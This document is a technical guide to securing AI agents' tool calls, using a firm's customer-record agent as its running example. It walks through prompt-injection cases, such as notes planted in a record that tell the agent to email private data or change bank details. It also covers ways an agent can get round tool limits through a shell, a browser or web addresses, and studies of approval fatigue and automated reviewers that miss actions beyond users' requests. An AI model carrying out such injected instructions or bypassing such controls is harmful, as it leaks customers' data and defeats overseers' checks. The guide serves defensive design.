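With URL mode, `accept` arrives before the user has done anything on the page. They might close it or mistype their password. When the client retries the call, the server has to check its own records for whether the user finished, and return another input-required result if they haven't. The payment example in the Python guide follows this rule. After `accept`, its tool directs the user to complete the payment in the browser and doesn't record the deposit as paid.

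The server must also confirm that the person who opens the page is the person whose client made the call. The specification describes a case in which a dishonest user starts the process and tricks a colleague into opening the link. Without this check, when the colleague logs in to an outside account, the server attaches that account to the dishonest user's session. The server can compare the identity in the browser's login session with the identity in the client's access token.

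### Who gave the answer

When a customer's record is changed, the firm may need to know that a particular staff member supplied the number. Neither `Command(resume=...)` nor an `accept` message proves this by itself, because software sends the answer in both cases. This follows from how the two mechanisms work, though LangChain and the Model Context Protocol don't state it as a general rule.

LangGraph accepts a resume value from any code that can call the graph with the right thread identifier. That code could be the page where the staff member typed the number, a test script, a colleague's browser or another agent. The value contains no evidence of its origin unless the host adds some. A field such as `"answered_by": "staff-12"` doesn't prove who answered, because the sender can make it up.

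MCP clients have the same freedom. In the Python guide, the sample client prints the server's question and immediately returns `accept` with a prepared answer. The guide recommends this behaviour for tests and says a real application would show a form. The AI SDK, a TypeScript library for building AI applications, also leaves collecting the answer to the application's code. Its sample handler returns made-up data, including a password, which the July revision forbids servers to request through a form. If a developer left either handler in a finished product, the server would receive well-formed answers that no person had given.

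The specification warns servers not to trust a user's identity just because the client reports it, since a client can forge that information. A verified access token is better evidence, but it only shows whose account the client is using. It doesn't show whether a person filled in the form, because a program with a valid token can do that too.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
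|---|---|---|
| A resume value for the right thread | Code with access to the graph sent the value | Whether a person chose it, and who |
| `accept` with a valid access token | A client acting for this account sent the reply | Whether the account's owner saw the question |
| An unaltered, protected `requestState` | The server issued this state for a matching call | Whether a person answered |
| A button on the server's own page, after a fresh login | Someone with the user's login details pressed the button | Whether she understood the request or shared her details |

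To get the stronger evidence in the last row, the server must authenticate the person outside the message that carries the answer. URL mode can take her to a page for this, but the specification forbids servers from using URL mode in place of MCP authorization, so the server still has to check the client's access token. A fresh login or a security key is better than an existing browser session, because an agent that controls her browser can use that session. Authentication does not ensure that she reads the page carefully.

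LangChain recommends a similar separation when another system handles approvals. One node submits the job to that system and saves the job's identifier, and a separate node pauses the run. The host treats the resume value only as a signal to look up the job's status in the approval system, so a false value causes only an extra lookup. If the request changes, the host must submit a new job, because the earlier decision applied to the original request.

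### Asking for Ms Okafor's number

The firm can collect the missing number without giving the model any tools. In outline:

```python
class Phone(BaseModel):
    number: str = Field(pattern=r"^[0-9 +]{7,20}$")

def find_number(state):                     # the model has no tools here
    reply = call_model(state["staff_message"], tools=[])
    return {"number": reply.number}         # None if the message has no number

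def after_find(state):                      # conditional edge
    found = only_digits(state["number"] or "")
    typed = only_digits(state["staff_message"])
    return "write" if len(found) >= 7 and found in typed else "ask"

def ask(state):                             # no model call
    answer = interrupt(
        {"question": "What is the customer's new phone number?",
         "record_id": state["open_record"]},
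        response_schema=Phone)
    return {"number": answer.number}
```

In `find_number`, the model receives only the staff member's message and returns a number or nothing. It can't call a tool, and it doesn't receive the notes in Ms Okafor's record, so an instruction hidden there can't affect the result. If the model invents a number, `after_find` will almost certainly detect that its digits aren't in the message and send the run to `ask`. It won't detect the error if the message contains two numbers and the model returns the old one.

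The `ask` node doesn't call the model. The programmer wrote the question, and the node has no code before the pause that could run twice. LangGraph checks the format of the answer because `Phone` is a Pydantic class. The `write` node then copies the answer from the graph's state to the record, so the model can't alter it.

The web page that receives the answer has to establish who sent it before resuming the run:

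```python
def receive_answer(request):
    user = verify_login(request)            # from the login session
    case = CASES[request.case_id]
    if user != case.staff_member:
        return refuse("This is not your case.")
    log_answer(user, case, request.number)
    graph.invoke(
        Command(resume={"number": request.number}),
        {"configurable": {"thread_id": case.thread_id}})
```

The browser sends a case number, and the host looks up the thread identifier itself. A colleague who guesses the case number still can't answer, because `verify_login` identifies him from his own session. This check works only if `receive_answer` is the only way to resume the run. If the firm leaves LangGraph's interface open on its network, any program that can reach it can submit an answer without logging in as the staff member. If the agent has a tool that can send web requests to that interface,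 the model could answer the host's question itself.

The `write` node calls `update_record` from the host's code, so the call doesn't come from a model reply or go through the executor. The test against `pending` therefore doesn't apply, but the node should still run the other execution checks, because the staff member could have closed the case while the question was on her screen.

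## What a human approval establishes

An approval is a person's decision that one particular tool call may run. When the staff member types Ms Okafor's new phone number into the host's form, the staff member supplies information but hasn't yet agreed that the agent may write the number to record 4127 or email Ms Okafor about it. One form can collect both the information and the approval if it shows the whole action, such as "Change the phone number on record 4127 to ___", with a button to save the change and another to leave the record alone.

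An approval counts only if the person sees the call's real arguments, understands what the call will do and can refuse it. The call that runs must also be the one she approved. The host must verify her identity too, which the login check in `receive_answer` does.

### Seeing the call and understanding its effect

The host should build the approval screen from the recorded call, not from the model's description of the call. A model that has followed an injected note could describe a change of bank details as a routine update.

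Even the real arguments can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, users approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on their files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* that most Claude Code users are developers who can read such commands. It doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, so it relies on fixed boundaries there.

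The effect of an action can also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows the problem.

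The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six malicious proposals.

| What the screen showed | Malicious proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
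| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen's advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with that screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the malicious proposals, and they had more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary user because half of the proposals they saw were malicious.

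For a change to Ms Okafor's record, the screen should show her name, the old and new values, and the staff member's original request. For an email, it should show the full text and list any other record used to write it.

The person must also be able to say no before anything happens. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that a human always be able to deny tool calls. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. It fixed them by not processing a project's own settings until the user had said they trusted the folder.

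### Running the call that the person approved

The host can save the proposed call before the pause and run that saved copy afterwards. In outline, for changes to a record:

```python
def prepare(state):
    call = state["proposed_call"]
    record = load(call["record_id"])
    return {"shown": {"call": call,
                      "old_value": record[call["field"]],
                      "version": record["version"]}}

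def approve(state):
    return {"approved": interrupt(state["shown"]) is True}

def run(state):
    shown = state["shown"]
    if not state["approved"] or not still_permitted(shown["call"], state):
        return {"result": "Not changed."}
    saved = write_if_version(shown["call"], shown["version"])
    return {"result": "Changed." if saved else "Record has changed. Ask again."}
```

`prepare` saves the call, the old phone number and the record's version number, which the database increases with every write. The staff member sees these in the `interrupt` payload. If she approves, `run` repeats the execution checks and passes on the saved call, so the model cannot change the arguments after her decision.

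The first two nodes have to be separate because LangGraph restarts a node from the beginning after a pause. If `approve` loaded the record itself, it would load it again after her answer, and the version would match even if a colleague had changed the record during the pause. Since any node can write to the shared state, the firm should keep `shown` in a protected table, as it does with `pending`.

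Some approval screens let the reviewer edit the arguments. Her approval then applies to the edited call, and the host should run its execution checks on that version. If the model later changes the arguments, the host has to ask her again.

### When an approval goes stale

Suppose the agent proposes the new phone number on Friday afternoon, and the staff member doesn't see the request until Monday. Over the weekend, Ms Okafor gives a different number to a colleague, who saves it. The request still shows the details from Friday, so approving it on Monday would replace the newer number with the one the agent proposed.

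LangChain advises programmers to re-read external state, such as prices, stock levels and policies, after a long pause and before any action that changes something. In the outline above, `write_if_version` does this for the record. The database compares the version numbers and writes the change in a single operation, so nobody can alter the record in between. An email has no version number, so the host would have to look up the customer's address again and compare it with the one on the screen.

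The staff member's permission can lapse too, for instance if the firm gives the case to someone else, so `still_permitted` has to use current information. The host should also set its own time limit on requests, because LangGraph will wait indefinitely for an answer.

When a separate system handles approvals, the host uses the resume value only as a signal to look up the decision in that system. If the job is still pending there, LangChain advises pausing again instead of submitting a second job.

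### Approving a tool for a whole session

Many programs offer a "don't ask again" button. If the staff member clicks it for `send_email`, she allows every later call in that session without seeing the recipient or message, so she is setting a standing rule rather than approving each call. The operator of a remote MCP server can also change what the tool does after she has clicked.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts. Many users had also written rules that allow any Python command, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

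*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing permission rules on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed each action individually and blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and its rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

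The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 66.8 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that was asked about every action individually. Selection may explain part of that gap, since people who chose "never" had removed the prompts they were most likely to refuse. But the overall difference in blocking already includes those automatic refusals. Participants in all the groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is weak evidence of how well a design protects them.

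A narrower rule can be safer than either approving a whole session or asking for approval each time. The firm could allow changes to the phone and address fields of the open record until the case closes, and enforce that rule in the code that runs the execution check.

### What acceptance rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate would also be high if most requests were harmless.

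Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer checks every one. If she refuses 14 of the harmful calls and approves everything else, her acceptance rate is 99.86 per cent. A perfect reviewer would accept 99.8 per cent, and someone who approved every call without reading it would accept 100 per cent. These rates are within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so they barely distinguish the three reviewers.

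Nobody has published the share of requests in Claude Code that are harmful. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that only 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible, according to a summary by Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering. Irreversible isn't the same as harmful, but the low figure suggests that most requests carry little risk.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do push back on some requests. But a developer can reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the program, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

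### Tests with a planted command

Planting a harmful request gives better evidence because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

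Anthropic published this result to support a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. The fall over a session fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more prompts they see. It could also partly reflect differences between testers, since faster clickers reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Still, the bias would have to be very large for human approval to be reliable protection when the measured figure was 13.6 per cent.

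People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the same autonomy study that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions, this rose to over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for code edits, which a developer can undo, but interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

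### How well automated reviewers perform

By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode, released as a preview in March 2026, replaces most of these prompts with an automated reviewer. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer. For riskier actions, the reviewer, a second model, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither can lead it to a bad decision.

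The reviewer makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass over whatever the first one flagged. The agent can try another approach after a block, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

| Test set | Who made the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
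| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Anthropic | Missed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks on coding sessions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Missed 7%, down from 12% before changes |

The 17 per cent represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Yan also cites an outside stress test in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

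Anthropic also compared real sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the results from the planted commands, because the sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model graded the harm, and users may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

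Adding a person after the automated reviewer would have helped little in the planted test. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Careful experts might do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Asking about every call or only consequential ones

The argument for asking for approval less often is that it saves the reviewer's attention for the calls that need it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a system that sends its reviewer about five actions a day to approve with one that sends about 500. After 300 harmless requests, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain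 actions should go to human reviewers. The same document mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

Whether this helps depends on the filter that picks the calls. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer 1,000 of the same 10,000 calls, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The other two harmful calls run without review.

| What the reviewer sees | Share of harmful calls she catches | Harmful calls that run |
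|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 calls | 70% | 6 |
| 1,000 calls, 18 of them harmful | 70% | 7.4 on average |
| 1,000 calls, 18 of them harmful | 90% | 3.8 on average |
| 1,000 calls, 12 of them harmful | 100% | 8 |

With 18 harmful calls in the smaller set, the reviewer has to catch more than 78 per cent of them for the filter to be an improvement. If the filter finds only 12, she catches fewer than she did when she saw everything, even if she catches all 12.

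Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In one of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked those seven 53.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the group that saw all 18. The study lasted 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue, so the result may not hold over a working day.

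The reason to ask about every call is that a person may notice what the filter misses. A filter might classify the copying step in the invoice example as harmless, and would do the same with many reads of private data. A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would miss a wrong phone number. The firm can correct the number later, but until then a customer's calls could go to a stranger.

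Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands after 50 prompts. For agents that make hundreds of calls a day, it therefore seems better to reduce the number of prompts with limits that don't depend on anyone's attention than to ask a person to approve every call. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that running commands inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use.

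The record-keeping agent can work without most approval prompts. The execution check already limits `get_record` to the open case and blocks changes to bank details, so the staff member doesn't need to decide about either. The host should ask her to approve the change to Ms Okafor's record and the email that confirms it, and can show both exact calls on one screen. To test whether staff read that screen, the firm could occasionally include an incorrect change that the host will never run and count how many people refuse it.

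## What permitted tools can still do, and limits set outside the agent program

The record-keeping agent can work without most approval prompts only because the execution check refuses the worst calls. The firm therefore needs to know what that check guarantees and what the agent can still do with permitted calls.

### The exact guarantee

If every tool call goes through the executor, and the executor checks the phase in the host's state just before running a tool and refuses any tool not permitted in that phase, then only tools permitted in that phase can run through the executor.

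This is true almost by definition, but it is useful because it assumes nothing about the model. It holds whether the model makes a mistake, follows an injected note or obeys a dishonest employee, and it will still hold if the firm switches to a different model. It does depend on the surrounding software:

- The executor must be the only route to the tools' code. Web search that a provider runs on its own servers bypasses it, and so does a node that calls `update_record` directly.
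- Only trusted code may change p. A tool that starts the write phase whenever the model calls it breaks this condition.
- Each name must still refer to the code that the programmer accepted. The operator of a remote MCP server can replace that code at any time.
- The agent must not be able to alter the executor or the table of permitted tools, for example by editing the host's files.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers which tools run but not their effects. Let s be the current state of everything the tools can affect, including the database, sent mail, files and the conversation. Let Reach(s, p) be the set of states that some sequence of calls a₁(x₁), a₂(x₂), …, aₙ(xₙ) can produce from s, where every tool aᵢ is in A(p) and the execution check accepts every call. Hiding or refusing a tool prevents an outcome only if that outcome lies outside Reach(s, p), meaning that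 no sequence of permitted calls can produce it.

In the first phase, Reach(s, p) is tiny. The agent can only call `get_record` on the open case, so the most it can do is copy record 4127 into the conversation. In the second phase the set is much larger, even with the firm's rules on arguments. Suppose the record contains an internal note saying that staff suspect Ms Okafor of fraud. The agent can read the record and email that note to her. Both calls pass the rules, because the record is the open one and the recipient is the customer. The agent can also change her address to a stranger's. If another of the firm's systems posts statements to the address on file, it will send her next statement to the stranger without another tool call.

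The guarantee doesn't limit how often a tool runs either. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) describes an agent at GitHub that only had to scan local file changes. In one run it made 342 calls to a repository search tool that it didn't need, 58 per cent of all its tool calls. Those searches did little harm beyond their cost, but the same behaviour with `send_email` would fill a customer's inbox, so the host should also limit the number of calls per case.

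### Tools that can do another tool's job

Suppose the firm leaves `send_email` out of A(p) but gives the agent a shell, a tool that runs any command on the host's machine, to help it tidy up address lists. If the machine has a mail program, the model can send a message with a shell command, and the executor receives only a permitted call to `run_command`. If the database password is in a settings file, the model can also change records through the shell. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent with a shell can search configuration files, keys and logs for credentials, then upload them to the web or hide them in public comments.

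Once a shell is in A(p), Reach(s, p) includes everything the operating system allows the shell's process to do, so leaving other tools off the list achieves very little. Searching each command for forbidden words is a weak fix, because a short script can assemble a forbidden command from pieces.

An agent with a browser logged in as the staff member can bypass the restrictions through the firm's own web pages. It can click the button that starts the write phase, or type a new phone number into the case-management system without calling `update_record`.

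Some agents, which Microsoft calls CodeAct agents, act by writing programs that call the tools as ordinary functions. Microsoft's progressive tool exposure isn't available for them because the model receives a single tool for running code instead of a separate schema for each function. Calling `add_tools` from inside the sandbox raises an error. The programmer can change the available functions only between runs, so the record-keeping agent would need one run for reading and another for writing. The execution check would also have to move into the functions themselves or the layer that connects them to the sandbox, because a check on the code-running tool happens only once per program, and one program can call `get_record` a thousand times.

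A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out, as an email tool can. A web address can contain almost any text, so a request to an attacker's site with Ms Okafor's phone number in the address gives the attacker the number, whatever page comes back. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a link can leak data in the same way if the user clicks it.

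The firm could restrict the tool to addresses that its own code supplies. The model could then leak information only through its choice of page. Choosing one of eight pages conveys three bits, so a single request falls far short of revealing a phone number, but many requests together could reveal one.

### What outlasts a phase, and what needs no tool

Suppose a note in Ms Okafor's record contains an instruction for the model to email her details to a stranger. The note has no effect in the reading phase because the agent has no email tool. But it stays in the conversation, so when the staff member starts the write phase, the host's next request to the model contains both the note and the description of `send_email`. Separating the phases only delays the attack, and the rule on recipients has to stop it.

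Private data stays in the conversation too. If the host uses one conversation for several customers, the details from record 4128 are still there when the staff member opens Ms Okafor's case. The execution check compares the record number and the recipient with the open case, but it doesn't check whose details are in the text of an email. The agent could therefore send one customer's details to another, because of an injected instruction or by mistake.

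Starting a new conversation doesn't always solve this, because the agent can store text in the database. An address field that accepts any text can hold an instruction, which the agent will read as part of the record in a later run.

The model can also get things done through the user. In the reading phase it can't change Ms Okafor's bank details, but it can tell the staff member that the customer has asked for the change and explain where to make it. The staff member has permission to make the change in the case-management system, where the agent's execution check doesn't apply. Sometimes developers want this behaviour. GitHub tells customers that if their settings prevent its agents from proposing code changes directly, the agents can still write suggestions in comments for people to apply by hand. But tool restrictions also don't stop the model from giving a user instructions for a harmful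 task.

Whoever runs the host can change the list. For his demonstration, Czapla disabled Claudette's check by replacing one function with another that always let the call through. The firm's execution check protects it from the model and from employees who can only type messages, but not from a programmer who can edit the host or an employee who connects his own host to the records server. The server needs its own checks for those cases.

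### Willison's condition and Meta's Rule of Two

According to Willison, an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the agent may then collect the data and send it out. If any part is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, can't give the agent the instruction or can't receive the data.

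One tool can supply several parts. `get_record` returns private details along with notes that the customer wrote, and `send_email` supplies the last part, a way to send data out. The combination is common in software development. *GitInject* (2026) describes agents that hold a token for the repository, read code changes and comments from strangers, and post comments that every contributor can see.

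Some vendors sell filters that try to detect injected instructions. Willison is suspicious of those that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

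Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the condition to harmful actions as well as theft. An agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within a single context should not work on its own. Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

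The record-keeping agent has A and B while it reads, and it gains C when it starts writing in the same conversation. It then has all three, which breaks the rule, even though it never has more tools than its current phase needs.

Meta does allow an agent to change properties during a session, but in its example the change goes the other way. The agent starts with internet access and no private data (A and C). Before it opens any internal system, the host permanently turns off outside communication, which leaves A and B. The agent then can't send out the private data it reads. The host would also have to turn off writing, because text from the internet is still in the conversation and could lead the agent to damage a record.

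The firm can comply by giving up one property:

| Property given up | Change to the record-keeping agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | `get_record` leaves out the notes and any other free text from customers | The agent can't deal with requests that customers make in the notes |
| B | The agent works only on invented records | It is useful only for testing |
| C | A person approves every change and email | Safety depends on the person noticing a bad call |

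Giving up A seems best for a change of address, because the staff member has already typed the new address and the agent doesn't need the notes. Relying on approval is weaker. Meta mentions users who confirm a warning without thinking, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a planted dangerous command.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause trouble. GitHub notes that a hijacked agent without secrets could flood a project with pointless reports. Meta says the rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, spam or help given to an attacker, and doesn't replace least privilege. The rule also depends on the execution check. Czapla notes that if developers keep private data away from an agent that reads the web, the data is no longer protected once the agent can call a data tool they never gave it.

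### Fixing the plan before reading the record

If the model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, that text can't add new actions. For Ms Okafor's new phone number, the host sends the model only the staff member's message and asks for a plan:

```json
[{"tool": "get_record"},
 {"tool": "update_record", "field": "phone",
  "value": "020 7946 0011"},
 {"tool": "send_email", "template": "phone_changed"}]
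```

The host fills in the record number and recipient, and ordinary code carries out only the steps in the saved plan. If the record contains a note with a request to change bank details, the host fetches the note with the record, but no model reads it. The email uses a fixed template, so the note's text can't get into it.

This works less well if the task depends on what the record contains. Suppose the staff member writes, "Ms Okafor left her new number in the notes, please update it." The plan can fix the tool and the field in advance, but the value has to come from the notes. A second model call without tools can extract it, and the host can check that it looks like a phone number. Whoever wrote the note can still choose the number, but can't make the agent change bank details or email a stranger.

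The programmer also has to plan for unexpected cases. If the record contains two phone numbers, a fixed plan has no step for asking which one to replace unless someone added it in advance. This design also doesn't protect against a dishonest staff member, because the plan comes from the staff member's message.

Willison mentions papers on designs that help application developers reduce the risk of prompt injection. He says these designs don't help users who combine tools from different sources themselves, because then nobody has designed the whole system.

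### Starting each phase in a fresh context

The firm could instead keep the two phases but start a new conversation for the second. In outline, using the `Phone` class that checks the numbers staff type in:

```python
def begin_writing(state):
    change = Phone(number=state["proposed_number"])
    state["messages"] = [write_request(change)]   # replaces the old messages
    state["phase"] = "write"
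```

`write_request` is the firm's own text with the number inserted. Nothing else from the first conversation reaches the second, and a string of digits can't contain an instruction. The limit is looser for a change of address, because an address field has to accept letters and could hold a short sentence.

The format of what the first model passes to the second matters more than starting a new conversation. If the first model writes a free-text summary, it may copy the injected instruction into it. Czapla quotes Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, describing summarising as one way his team reduces the risk of prompt injection. A summary probably does drop many injected instructions, but the host can't rely on that.

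The record-keeping agent can still use `get_record` in the write phase, so the model can fetch Ms Okafor's record again and bring the notes back into the fresh conversation. To prevent this, the firm has to remove `get_record` from the write phase or make it leave out the notes. The writing model then has no untrusted text to follow, but it also can't check the record to resolve a doubt. For a single phone number, there is little reason to use a model in the write phase, since ordinary code can make the update and send a standard email.

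### Tracking where data came from

The host can also label each piece of data with its origin and check the labels before data goes anywhere. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, explains one established method, decentralised information flow control. The method gives every data source, destination and agent two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label S records whose private data is involved, and the integrity label I records how far the data can be trusted.

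For an agent a and a resource r, the rules are:

- a may read r only if S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(r) ⊇ I(a).
- a may write to r only if S(r) ⊇ S(a) and I(r) ⊆ I(a).

For reading, the agent's integrity label is the minimum level of trust it accepts. The rule on secrecy when writing means that data can only go to places cleared for every private source the agent is allowed to read. If each customer record has its own secrecy tag, emails from the record-keeping agent work out like this:

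| Records the agent may read, S(a) | Destination | Destination's label, S(r) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4127} | Ms Okafor | {4127} | Allowed |
| {4127, 4128} | Ms Okafor | {4127} | Refused |
| {4127} | A stranger | {} | Refused |

The control in the second row stops details from another customer's record from reaching Ms Okafor by email, a leak that the ordinary execution check misses. The host refuses to send the email because the agent had access to record 4128, even if the message contains nothing from that record, so it doesn't have to examine the text. The labels won't keep the internal fraud note from Ms Okafor unless the firm gives such notes a separate tag that her address lacks.

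The integrity rules cause more difficulty because they can block legitimate writes as well as malicious ones. Suppose the bank-details and phone fields both require the tag `staff`, and the customer's notes don't have it. An agent that is allowed to read the notes can't include `staff` in its own label, so it can't write to either field. This blocks the injected change of bank details, but it also blocks the phone number that the staff member typed herself, because the label applies to the whole agent and not to the number.

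The firm then has to hide the notes, track individual values instead of the whole conversation, or let a person vouch for the change. GitHub's system hides content below a chosen level of trust. It also lets a project's maintainers vouch for a particular comment by adding a label or an emoji reaction, which raises the comment's trust level.

The program that compares the labels can stay very small, because it only tests whether one set of tags contains another, whatever the tags mean. This fits the requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to inspect. Separate code for each data source assigns the tags, and a mistake there would still let data through.

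### Credentials, separate processes and network rules

In the controls described so far, the host or something it controls makes every decision. The firm can also set limits that hold even if the model takes over the whole host. For instance, the firm can give the agent a read-only database account. `update_record` then fails even if the executor runs it by mistake, and so does a shell command that attempts the same change, because the database checks every write regardless of which tool it comes from. Narrow MCP scopes work similarly if the server enforces them.

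This protection is lost if the same machine also holds the password for an account that can write, because an agent with shell access may find it. Kearns recommends separating read paths from write paths, and enforcing permissions somewhere the server's owner controls instead of relying on the agent to behave well. He is particularly concerned about servers that use their own broad credentials to act for many users. A caller with few permissions can trick such a server into using its greater permissions on the caller's behalf, a problem known as the confused deputy.

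The firm can move writing into a separate process that contains no model:

```python
# Agent's process: read-only database account
def propose_update(record_id, field, value):
    QUEUE.add({"record_id": record_id, "field": field, "value": value})

# Writer's process: may write, runs no model
def apply_next():
    change = QUEUE.take()
    case = open_case_for(change["record_id"])
    if case and permitted(change, case) and approved(change, case):
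        save(change)
```

When the model calls `propose_update` with Ms Okafor's new number, the function only adds the proposal to a queue. A separate program, the writer, looks up the open case in the firm's system, applies the rules on fields and checks for the staff member's approval before it saves the change. An attacker who gains full control of the agent's process through an injected note can fill the queue with bad proposals, but can't skip the writer's checks.

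A sandbox limits which files the processes of a shell or code interpreter can open and which machines they can contact. If the network rules allow only the records server and the model provider, a request to an attacker's website fails no matter which program sends it. But allowing a site usually allows everything on it, including pages where anyone with an account can post text for others to read.

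### How GitHub separates reading from writing

GitHub's Agentic Workflows combine most of these limits in one product. They run AI agents for routine work on software projects, such as sorting bug reports or updating documentation. GitHub (2026) released them as a public preview on 11 June. The threat model in *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has.

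Suppose a project wants an agent to answer new issues, which are reports and requests that people post on the project's page. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture* and its other documentation, a run goes as follows:

1. A maintainer writes the agent's instructions in plain language, along with settings for its tools, permissions and network access. A compiler checks the settings and turns them into fixed stages for GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs. Changing the settings requires compiling again.
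2. Someone posts an issue. The system cleans up its text, for example by removing links to sites that aren't on the allowed list.
3. The agent starts in a container (an isolated environment on a shared machine) with read-only permissions. Its web traffic goes through a firewall that allows only listed domains.
4. The agent decides to reply and calls a tool for adding comments. The tool saves the comment in a file and posts nothing.
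5. After the agent has finished, ordinary code checks that the workflow allows this type of action, that the agent hasn't exceeded the permitted number, and that the text contains no access tokens or forbidden links.
6. By default, a second model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code changes. It can stop the run but has no permission to write.
7. A separate job, with permission to write to issues but not to code, posts the comment.

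GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, says the agent declares the operations it intends. Each phase is a separate job with its own credentials, and the agent has stopped running before any writing starts. A maintainer can also require a person's approval before the last job, and GitHub's infrastructure enforces that requirement.

The record-keeping agent could work the same way. It would read record 4127 with a read-only account and save a proposed phone number, and a later job would make the change. But the agent would have stopped by then, so it couldn't react to the result. If the database rejected the number, the firm would have to start another run.

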